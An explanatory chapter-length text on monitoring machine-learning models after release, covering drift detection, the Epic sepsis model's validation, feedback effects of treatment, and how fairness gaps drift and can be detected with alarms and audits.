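A model given wrong numbers still calculates a score, so it does not produce the kind of error message that shows an engineer where to start investigating a fault in an ordinary program. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the usual measures of software health, such as availability and response time, can therefore look normal while the predictions get worse.

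Suppose that after an update, the hospital's records software stops passing on the number of earlier admissions, and the discharge system enters 0 instead. The model still gives every patient a 1 or a 0, but it selects fewer patients because everyone now seems to be in hospital for the first time. Staff receive a shorter list, which could just as well mean that patients were healthier that month.

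A fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, caused an obvious failure and a hard-to-notice one at the same time. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely visitors are to be bots. On 18 November 2025, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that this system needs. Newer servers could not handle the file and returned error pages. Older servers kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who filtered visitors by score turned away real people. The error pages were obvious because they took major websites offline, but the zeros looked like ordinary scores. Even with the obvious errors, Cloudflare first suspected an attack, as Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports.

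Less obvious faults can last much longer. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology companies. One team took a few months to notice that a filter in its data processing was excluding a quarter of the data. Another team's model started producing far fewer predictions than usual, which led the team to discover that a feature was arriving empty. That team was lucky, since many models would have kept producing predictions at the same rate.

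### The monitoring procedure

A monitoring system compares the model's current inputs and results with those from a period when it worked acceptably. For the hospital, the procedure has six steps:

1. Before release, choose a reference period with known outcomes, such as the test records. Decide what to measure, how large a change will raise an alert and who will receive it.
2. For each new patient, log the features as the model received them, the score, the decision, the model version and whether staff made the visit. Add the outcome when it becomes known.
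3. At fixed intervals, compute the same statistics on the new records and on the reference period.
4. If a statistic passes its threshold, alert someone who has the time and the authority to act.
5. Find the cause.
6. Choose a response that fits the cause, and check that it worked.

The exact features matter in the second step because the hospital's main database may show the right number of earlier admissions even when the model received zeros. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software usually does the comparing and alerting steps. People still do much of the work of setting up the system and finding causes.

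Finding the cause is often the slowest part. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides the search into three questions. Which team's part of the system did the change start in? Which component there could have introduced it? If nothing inside the system explains it, did something change in the outside world? A team in one of the paper's focus groups had spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that loads its data. The team had a record of every version, but nobody had connected it to the alerts.

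The right response to a change in the data depends on its cause, even when different causes produce the same data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. If recorded listening falls because users have lost interest, more of them will cancel and the model may need retraining. Recorded listening can also fall because the software failed to match users with their listening records and entered zeros. Those users are as loyal as before, so the service should fix the matching rather than change the model.

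### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of drift and separate natural causes from faults in the data. The three kinds are as follows, with X for the features, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the outcome.

| Kind | What changes | Signal | Example in the hospital |
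|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | P(X), the mix of feature values | Each feature's distribution differs from the reference period | A new ward discharges more elderly patients |
| Prediction drift | P(Ŷ), the mix of predictions | The selection rate or the distribution of scores changes | The model selects 20% of patients instead of 30% |
| Concept drift | P(Y \| X), the chance of an outcome for people with the same features | Errors increase once outcomes are known | A home-care service closes, so patients who used to manage now need visits |

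A data fault usually appears as feature drift. Missing values, impossible values and tables that have stopped updating help distinguish it from a real change in the patients.

The hospital can detect the first two kinds of drift on the same day, but neither proves that the model has become less accurate, since it may judge the elderly patients from the new ward just as well. Concept drift is more dangerous and harder to see. When the home-care service closes, the same sort of patients arrive and the model selects the same share of them, so their features and predictions look normal while more patients who need a visit don't get one. Only two of the 94 sources in the review monitored concept drift. In the focus groups, teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary figures for predictions, but teams in only four tracked outcomes.

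### Measuring drift in sepsis alerts

The population stability index measures how far the current shares of some categories have moved from their reference shares. If r is the reference share of a category and c its current share, then

index = sum over all categories of (c − r) × ln(c / r).

The index is 0 if nothing has changed. Some of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* tracked a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between past and live features. The index is the sum of that divergence in both directions.

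Real data for a calculation come from Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, it raised alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9.4%. Three weeks after, it raised them for 1,363 of 6,634, or 20.5%. With "alert" and "no alert" as the two categories, the index is

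(0.205 − 0.094) × ln(0.205/0.094) + (0.795 − 0.906) × ln(0.795/0.906) ≈ 0.10.

A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift, and higher values as a major one. By this rule the change barely deserves attention, but the share of patients with alerts had more than doubled, and total alerts had risen by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after its nurses reported getting too many.

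A significance test can err in the other direction. Seven weeks before the first cases, 863 of 10,105 patients had alerts, and four weeks before, 983 of 10,245 did. The standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a monitor with a 5% limit would have raised an alarm over a change of one percentage point. The test is only approximate here, because a patient who stays for several days counts more than once, but in a large sample even trivial changes are statistically significant.

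Neither calculation shows whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They add that even correct alerts may not have suited the situation, because hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A threshold should be based on what a change would mean for staff or patients. Suppose the hospital's model normally selects 296 of every 1,000 patients and the visiting staff can manage 330. An alert above 330 would mean the list is longer than staff can handle, and it would rarely be a false alarm, since random variation alone would usually leave the number between about 268 and 324. The hospital also needs a lower limit because patients wrongly left off a short list may not know that they missed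 anything, whereas staff will complain if the list is too long.

Many thresholds lack such a reason. In their review of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues give the example of an engineer's rule to raise an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. Engineers often record such rules only in chat messages or personal notes, so their successors can't tell whether the ten percent was calculated or guessed.

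More checks also produce more false alarms. If the hospital tests 40 features every week at the 5% level, it can expect two false alarms a week when nothing is wrong. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* reports from interviews that engineers grow tired of the alerts and silence them, and may then miss a real decline. The problem was worst for people on call, who look after the models for a week or two at a time. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later account of the interviews, describes a company that was building another model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. This could reduce false alarms, but if exhausted engineers wrongly ignored an alert, it would also become less likely to appear again.

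A focus-group team found a simpler remedy, which is to treat a shift as important only if several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. This works well for broken data feeds, but it would not reveal concept drift, which may change neither signal.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted. Monitoring an earlier outcome can shorten the wait. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well a model for 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. A hospital could also count patients who return to the emergency department within a week of discharge. An early outcome is useful only if it tends to change when the later one does, which the hospital can check in past records.

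Another option is to estimate accuracy without new outcomes. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to reference-period patients who resemble current patients, then calculating the model's accuracy on the weighted records. It assumes that patients with the same features still have the same chance of needing a visit.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues tested importance weighting on the streaming data by estimating the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision and the true positive rate. When the mix of users changed, the estimates were off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 when assuming that nothing had changed. But when a simulated fault set listening activity to zero in half the records, the estimates were off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 when assuming no change. The method had treated active users with false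 zeros as people who had stopped listening. A team therefore has to rule out a data fault before trusting such an estimate.

Some outcomes never occur because decisions based on the model's predictions prevent them. For example, a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Teams in two focus groups dealt with this by making predictions for a small random share of cases and not acting on them. Other teams could not, because of regulations or the harm of leaving a real problem untreated. A hospital using this method, for example, would have to withhold visits from patients it believes need them.

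### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose the hospital counts a patient as having needed a visit if they fall seriously ill within 30 days of discharge, and that visits prevent half of these illnesses. The original model selects 296 of 1,000 patients, including 224 who need a visit, and misses 56 others who need one. After release, 112 of the 224 stay well because of their visit, so the records count them as wrong selections. Although the model has not changed, its precision appears to drop from 224/296 = 76% to 112/296 = 38%, and its true positive rate from 80% to 112/168 = 67%. Both figures would be zero if every visit prevented illness.

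*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When a model raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed true positive rate was off by about 40% and the observed precision by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

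Their correction adds back the illnesses that the model prevented. If E is the reduction in the overall rate of illness, then

corrected precision = observed precision + E / selection rate.

In the example, the model prevents 112 illnesses per 1,000 patients, so the result is 0.378 + 0.112/0.296 = 0.757, the original 76%. E is hard to find because nobody sees what would have happened to the visited patients without a visit. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, assuming that the hospital has measured everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill. No test can confirm this assumption. Of the 704 patients the model does not select, 648, or 92%, stay well. This share needs no correction, provided the model affects care only through its selections, so a fall in it would be a real warning.

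A steady or rising performance score can also hide harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited lose their treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUC goes up. A hospital therefore has to monitor patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

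### The Epic sepsis model before and after its revision

The sepsis model performed worse than its vendor reported even before the pandemic. Epic Systems, a large vendor of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, and only 12% of those involved sepsis.

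Many hospitals would have had trouble noticing the missed sepsis cases from alerts alone. Nurses can see that there are too many alerts, but a patient who has sepsis and triggers no alert doesn't appear in the alert log. Someone had to compare the model's scores with patient outcomes to find the 1,709 missed cases.

Much of the gap came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the moment they recognised it. Singh considers this definition of little use to hospitals and patients, though he does not call Epic's analysis wrong. The fault was present at release,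 so it was not drift. A local test beforehand would have revealed it.

External tests of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the cut-off was set to find 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the old version's share. That cut-off was a score of 14 in one health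 system and 37 in another, so no single cut-off suits every hospital.

The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. The study's definition of sepsis requires a clinician to have ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert can prompt both orders, so a false alarm could be counted as correct, whereas treatment in the hospital example made a good model look bad. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels after the change, which suggests that any such effect was small.

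The second version has been slow to replace the first. In August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

### Repairing, retraining and withdrawing

After diagnosing a problem, the hospital can choose among several responses.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A data feed is broken | Repair it, and select patients by another method in the meantime |
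| A new model version does worse than the last | Roll back to the earlier version |
| Scores rank patients well but are too high or too low overall | Recalibrate, so that about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 need a visit |
| The features now relate differently to need | Retrain on recent records |
| No available version is safe enough | Withdraw the model |

Rolling back does not help if the earlier version depends on the same broken feed. Several engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* kept a simpler model in reserve as well as older versions. For the hospital, the simpler model could be one that doesn't use earlier admissions.

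Some teams retrain automatically, either on a schedule or when a drift statistic passes its threshold. This works well for gradual change, such as an ageing population, because nobody has to notice each small shift. However, the model may also learn from faulty data as if it were normal. If the hospital retrained while the faulty feed showed zero earlier admissions for every patient, the new model would learn nothing from that feature and would still not use it after someone repaired the feed. The alert would also stop if the hospital used the faulty records as its new reference period.

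Retraining on outcomes that treatment has changed is also risky. The 112 patients who stayed well because of a visit would enter the new training data as people who had not needed one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes this feedback loop in intensive care.

Moving the reference period forward can also hide a slow decline. If accuracy falls by one percentage point a month and the monitor compares each month only with the previous one, a three-point threshold will never trigger an alert, even after accuracy has fallen 12 points in a year. The hospital should therefore keep one fixed reference period. Before replacing the model each time, it should validate the training data and compare the old and new models on the same recent patients.

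### How well monitoring works in practice

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems with machine-learning systems in use. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still monitored by hand because the tools were too complex or did not suit their field. The researchers recruited participants through social media, direct messages and a paid panel, so the 70% figure may not hold for the whole industry.

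There is much less evidence that monitoring tools catch such problems. In the 2026 review, 78 of the 94 sources presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on fixed data or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in a live system. Many of the 45 were vendors' websites. One vendor reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, which does not show that the product finds faults.

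Before relying on its monitor, the hospital can test it on a month of old records by setting earlier admissions to zero or deleting a quarter of the patients. It can then check whether an alert arrives, how long that takes, and whether the person who receives it can find the cause. It should also run the monitor on several unaltered months to count false alarms.

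## How fairness changes after release and how to detect it

Fairness drift is a change over time in the gap between groups in a model's results, and it can happen even if nobody changes the model. Four fifths of the hospital's patients belong to group A, so overall figures mostly reflect how well the model works for that group and can stay steady while results for group B get worse.

### How an unchanged model can become less fair

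A group's selection rate is b × t + (1 − b) × f, where b is its base rate and t and f are the model's true and false positive rates. The selection rate can therefore change with the base rate even if the model stays the same. Here, t is 0.8 and f is 0.1 in both groups. Suppose a hard winter raises group A's base rate from 0.30 to 0.40, while group B's stays at 0.20. Group A's selection rate rises from 0.31 to 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.38, and group B's stays at 0.24. The gap doubles from −0.07 to −0.14 and the disparate impact ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.63, although equalised odds still holds exactly.

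Giving visits to more patients in group A is reasonable if more of them are ill. But the model now selects 352 of every 1,000 patients, and staff can visit only 330. If the hospital raises the cut-off to shorten the list, some patients in group B will lose a visit they would have had a year earlier, even though their own health is the same.

An alert on the total number of selections would work here, but it can miss other shifts completely. In the earlier data validation example, the base rate moved to 0.32 in group A and 0.12 in group B. The model would then select about 259 patients from group A and 37 from group B. The total is still 296, but the gap is again −0.14. The hospital therefore has to track each group's selection rate separately.

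Fairness can drift while a model's outputs stay fixed. *Fairness Drift* (2026) studies a property-valuation system whose valuations stay the same between reassessments while market prices move. If two houses are each valued at $200,000 and their prices rise to $240,000 and $210,000, the first is now valued at 83% of its price and the second at 95%. The direction of the drift depends only on how prices change relative to each other. In the South suburbs, drift reduced the disparity before the next reassessment and left the new model less to correct, so a simple before-and-after comparison would understate how much such a model can correct.

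### Which measures survive a change in base rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to each fairness measure when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They assume that within each group, people with a positive label have the same mix of features as before, and so do people with a negative label. In the hospital, this would mean that more people fall ill but the illness looks the same in their files. Under that assumption, they prove three results:

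- The true and false positive rates in each group stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds at release still does.
- Selection rates rise or fall in a straight line with base rates, so a model can lose statistical parity.
- Precision changes too, but along a curve, so a model can also lose equal precision. In the hospital, precision in group A rises from 77% to 84% after the hard winter, while group B's stays at 67%.

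They also prove that a useful model can satisfy statistical parity both before and after the change only if the base rates move in one particular ratio:

change in A's base rate / change in B's base rate = (t − f in group B) / (t − f in group A).

For the hospital, both differences are 0.7, so the two base rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points. Changing them by the same proportion does not generally preserve parity, although a remark elsewhere in the paper suggests that it does. For example, if both of the hospital's base rates rose by a third, to 0.40 and 0.27, the gap would grow from −0.07 to −0.09.

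These results depend on the assumption about features. Suppose group A's base rate instead rises to 0.40 because a home-care service that mainly served group A closes, and 80 patients who didn't need visits before now do. Their files look just like those of patients who need no visit, so the model selects only 8 of them.

| | Before | Hard winter | Home-care service closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, group A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
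| Selection rate, group A | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Gap in selection rates (B − A) | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| True positive rate, group A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gap in true positive rates (B − A) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The base rate rises by the same amount in both cases, but a different fairness measure changes in each. After the closure, the gap in selection rates is unchanged, but the model misses 120 of the 320 patients in group A who need a visit. A hospital that relied on the theorem without checking its assumption would wrongly believe that equalised odds still held.

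The experiments in the paper can't show how often the assumption holds, because the researchers built the changes in their synthetic data to satisfy it. The results do confirm the algebra. The equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the gap in selection rates grew from near zero to more than 0.2.

### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1,739,666 surgical cases from Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals across the US. They trained three random forests on 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race as a feature. The researchers then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

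During that time, women's share of the cases rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The pandemic disrupted all three outcomes in 2020.

The researchers ran two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013 and used a drift detector on the other to monitor how far predicted risks differed from actual outcomes in the whole population. When that error grew, they used a statistical test to select the mildest adequate adjustment of the scores, based on recent cases. Over the decade, this led them to recalibrate the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, without retraining any of them.

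At the start, the models were more accurate for women than for men. The table shows the difference in percentage points and how it changed.

| Outcome | Initial accuracy gap (women − men) | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 9.6 | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death | 12.5 | Widened | Widened more slowly |
| Pneumonia | 9.0 | Widened | No detectable effect of the updates |

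Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating reduced some of the drift in the pneumonia gap, but when they tested the two versions, they found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.73 to 0.75).

The models were more accurate for women, but they detected a smaller share of women's complications than of men's. The true positive rate was 13.8 points lower for women than for men on readmission and 17.9 points lower on pneumonia. Complications were rarer among women, and a model can be accurate on such a group by correctly predicting that most of its members will have none.

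The pneumonia model showed the clearest drift by race. Its accuracy fell for both groups but faster for Black patients, and the gap widened. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, the gaps between racial groups stayed stable even though overall performance drifted.

The original pneumonia model's calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, stayed about the same for women and worsened for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model helped men more than women and left a wider gap in later years than the original model had without updates. Judged by the gap alone, the hospitals would have done better to leave the model unchanged, but that would not have helped women. A monitor should therefore record each group's result as well as the difference between groups.

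These mixed effects are unsurprising given how the updates worked. Men made up 91% of the cases, so a detector run on the whole population mostly responded to men. Recalibration also gives every patient with the same score the same adjustment, so it can't correct a score of 0.1 that means a 5% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another. The study did not test detectors or updates designed for each group.

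This study is the strongest evidence that fairness drifts in practice, because it covers a national population and examines real rather than simulated changes. The models were built for the study, so their predictions could not alter patients' care and distort the outcomes. The study is exploratory, however, because the researchers tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold of p < 0.01.

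### An alarm that adds up small excesses

A gap that is slightly too large every month may never look alarming in any one month. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up the excesses. In the version that Narla tested, the tolerance is a gap of 0.1 and there is a slack of 0.01 to absorb small fluctuations. In the usual form of the method, the running total S after each period is

S = max(0, previous S + size of the gap − 0.1 − 0.01),

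and the alarm goes off when S passes 0.1. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alert.

The hospital's new gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 to the total each period. The total goes from 0.03 to 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.12, so the alarm goes off in the fourth period. A steady gap of 0.12 would set it off in the 11th period, and a gap of 0.22 in the first. The original gap of 0.07 would never set it off.

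The alternative is to judge each period alone. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an alarm that does this in *Bias drift for models in production*. The user sets an allowed range for a bias measure, and the software calculates a confidence interval from the live data. It sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range. The monitoring service recalculates bias measures on labels as well as on predictions, which is close to what Shome and colleagues proposed for use after release. Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*.

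For the hospital, the two alarms perform similarly, and either would be a defensible choice. If each period has 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, a gap of −0.14 has a 95% interval of about −0.21 to −0.07. This overlaps the allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1, so a typical period would produce no alert. By chance, about one period in five would show a gap large enough to trigger one, so the average wait would be about five periods. For the cumulative alarm, a standard approximation gives an average wait of about four periods. If the real gap were exactly 0.1, each alarm would go off about once in 40 periods.

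### How the alarms did in tests

Narla tested the cumulative alarm on simulated drift only. After adjusting the cut-offs of 21 models, the study moved each model's gap in a straight line 60% of the way back to its original size. The results fell into three groups:

- Nine models set off the alarm within two steps of release, because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1.
- Five set it off seven or eight steps into the simulated drift. All five used the same law-school data.
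- Seven never set it off. One of them reached a gap of almost 0.13, but the excess did not accumulate for long enough.

Some of the nine early alerts came from groups too small to measure. With groups of fewer than 30 test records excluded, one income model was within the tolerance and another had a gap of 0.114. That gap is only 0.004 above the level at which the total starts to grow, so an alert would have taken 26 steps. The size of the simulated drift also depended on how much the adjustment had changed each model, so the test is weak evidence of which uses are most likely to drift.

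In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran a harder test, in which the measured gaps contained random variation. They generated three cohorts of synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases, for 48 runs in total. The alarm compared patients who had public or no insurance with those who had commercial insurance. It tracked the equalised-odds gap between the two groups, here the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Each period contained 1,200 patients. From the 20th period on, the researchers made the model miss more and more cases among patients with public or no insurance. They set the alert level at 4, 6 or 8 times the gap's standard deviation before the change.

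| Alert level | Changes detected | Average delay among those detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 periods | 59 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 periods | 27 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 periods | 11 |

At the middle level, the model scored about 3,000 patients on average before anyone received an alert, and no level detected every change.

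At the middle level, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That second cohort had the most variable gap before the change, so the rule gave it the highest alert level, even though the change was hardest to detect there. Three cohorts are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a hospital can't simply copy an alert level that worked elsewhere. Roy and colleagues recommend no default level.

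The two studies also measure the excess from different starting points. Narla's alarm uses a fixed tolerance, so the hospital's gap could grow from 0.07 to 0.11 without an alert. Roy and colleagues use the model's own earlier gap, so their alarm would go off in response to that growth, but not for a model that was unfair from the start and never changed. A hospital could run both alarms. Tools such as *FairMon* (2026), which lets users write a fairness condition and plots the relevant values as records arrive, make this easier, though someone still has to choose the limits.

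### How small groups limit detection

With few cases, an alarm can reliably detect only large gaps. If only 40 patients in group B need a visit, a true positive rate of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the model could find 32 of the 40 in one period and 28 in the next without having changed. The hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in true positive rates between the two groups only if the real gap were at least about 0.19, which means missing nearly eight more of the 40 patients. Combining four periods of data would halve the detectable gap to about 0.10, but patients would go without visits in the meantime.

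Even national data contain few deaths once they are split by group and quarter. The veterans' study had about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, with probably fewer than 40 deaths. It averaged about 500 operations per quarter on Asian and Pacific Islander patients, which would mean about five deaths at the overall death rate. For this reason, Davis and colleagues limited their racial comparisons to Black and White patients.

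If a group is very small, no test result can prove that it is disadvantaged. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum group size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model rejects 90% of all people, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before a test at the 5% level can show that the group is worse off. With 34 members, the probability that all are rejected by chance is 0.9³⁴, or 0.028, which is above the test's threshold of 0.025. The hospital's model passes over about 70% of patients, so by the same arithmetic the minimum is about 11.

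Fixed limits give erratic results below that size and somewhat above it. For one small group in the Compas reoffending data, Ferrara and colleagues found violations of a 0.1 limit in roughly half of 20 random splits of the same records. Their test, which accounts for group size, gave the same answer every time. A hospital that checked a small group against a fixed limit every month could see its alert switch on and off similarly.

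A monitor that reports no fairness gap may have too little data to detect one. In the study by Roy and colleagues, the gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, enough to detect only gaps of 0.33 or more. They recommend printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result, which takes no extra effort and would stop people from reading "no significant difference" as "fair".

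When the hospital replaces the model, it can measure changes in small groups more precisely by running the old and new versions on the same patients. Suppose the two versions disagree on 20 patients in group A and 10 in group B, and in each group the new version adds as many patients to the selection as it removes. The change in the selection gap then has a margin of error of about 0.03. If the hospital instead ran one version on this period's patients and the other on the next period's, the margin would be about 0.10. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) examines how reliable such paired comparisons are. Its procedure classifies the gap as having shrunk, grown or stayed within a set margin, or returns "inconclusive".

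### When the group is not on record

All these methods require the hospital to know which group each patient belongs to. Roy and colleagues point out that protected attributes are often missing or badly coded in real health records, and the missing entries are rarely a random sample.

Suppose 50 of the 200 patients in group B arrive as emergencies and nobody records their group. Their files contain little information, so the model selects only 3 of these patients. Among the other 150 it selects 45, or 30%. The measured gap with group A is then −0.01 instead of −0.07, which nearly hides the problem. The simplest remedy is to treat "not recorded" as a separate group, because its selection rate of 6% would stand out immediately.

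Wrong entries also make gaps look smaller, because they mix the groups together. If staff recorded 40 typical patients from each group as belonging to the other, the measured gap would shrink from −0.07 to about −0.05. If the error rate rose or fell, for example after a new admission form, the measured gap would change even though the model and the patients stayed the same.

Some teams use a substitute for missing demographic data. Narla had no data on race or sex for the consumer loans and grouped borrowers by income instead. That can reveal a gap between rich and poor borrowers, but not a gap between races within an income band. Whether a hospital may collect the missing data is a legal question.

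### Estimating fairness before outcomes arrive

Selection rates need no outcomes, so the hospital can compare them on the day of discharge. Under the assumption made by Asiaee and Aryan, it can also work out the new base rates by turning the selection-rate formula around:

base rate = (selection rate − f) / (t − f).

After the hard winter, group A's selection rate of 0.38 gives (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.40, which is correct. The hospital can then estimate each group's precision and error rate without waiting for anyone to fall ill. The estimate for group B is rough, at 0.20 ± 0.08, even if t and f are known exactly. Asiaee and Aryan used such estimates to set cut-offs in their synthetic data, and needed about 500 new patients per group to bring the gap in selection rates below 0.05. This also raised the equalised-odds gap, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, from 0.03 to about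 0.15.

The method fails without warning when its assumption is false. After the home-care service closes, group A's selection rate is still 0.31, so the formula returns the old base rate of 0.30. The method can never detect a change in equalised odds, because it assumes the true and false positive rates haven't changed.

Ferrara describes another check that needs no outcomes. For each decision, software calculates how much each feature contributed. A second model is then trained to predict the person's group from those contributions, and if it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This can expose biases that cancel out in the selection rates. The check would also flag an innocent difference, such as group B being younger when the model uses age, so a team would need to explain an alert before correcting the model.

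A small sample of real outcomes is more informative. The model passes over 552 patients in group A both before and after the closure, but the number of them who need a visit rises from 48 (9%) to 120 (22%). If the hospital phoned 100 of these patients after the closure, it could expect to find about 22 in need instead of 9, a difference too large to be due to chance. It should phone patients in group B as well, since the next closure may affect them.

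The visits may distort the recorded outcomes. Suppose visits prevent half of the illnesses among selected patients in group A but only a quarter in group B, perhaps because visits to group B are shorter. The records then contain 96 selected patients who fell ill and 48 missed ones in group A, for a true positive rate of 0.67. In group B they contain 24 selected patients who fell ill and 8 missed ones, for a rate of 0.75. The model appears to favour group B, although in both groups it finds 80% of the patients who would have fallen ill without a visit, and group B receives less effective care.

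### Auditing a model that keeps changing

An outside auditor must also deal with the possibility that the owner will replace the model after the audit. An earlier approach, from 2022, required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of test cases. In practice this prevented almost any real change, because a model that matches on all those cases is nearly the same model.

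*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) allows a model's decisions to change as long as the statistical parity gap stays the same. The auditor receives a sample of cases with the current model's decisions and does not need to know how the model works. The model's owner states which kinds of model it might switch to, such as random forests. The auditor estimates the current gap and then looks for models of those kinds with the same gap, up to a small error. A weak audit finds one such model, while a strong audit finds all of them.

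The number of cases needed to check parity depends on how many different patterns of group treatment the possible models can produce. Ajarra and Basu measure this with a new quantity, the SP dimension, which is never larger than the usual measure of how hard a type of model is to learn. Checking parity therefore needs no more information than learning the model, and sometimes less. But halving the permitted error takes about four times as many cases.

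They tested the method on the Compas data and on student results, with a logistic regression as the current model and a random forest or a neural network as the replacement. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 0.023 for Compas and 0.008 for the students. If the limit is 0.1, an error of 0.023 is tolerable when the gap is well below the limit, but with an estimated gap of 0.09 it would be unclear whether the true gap exceeds the limit.

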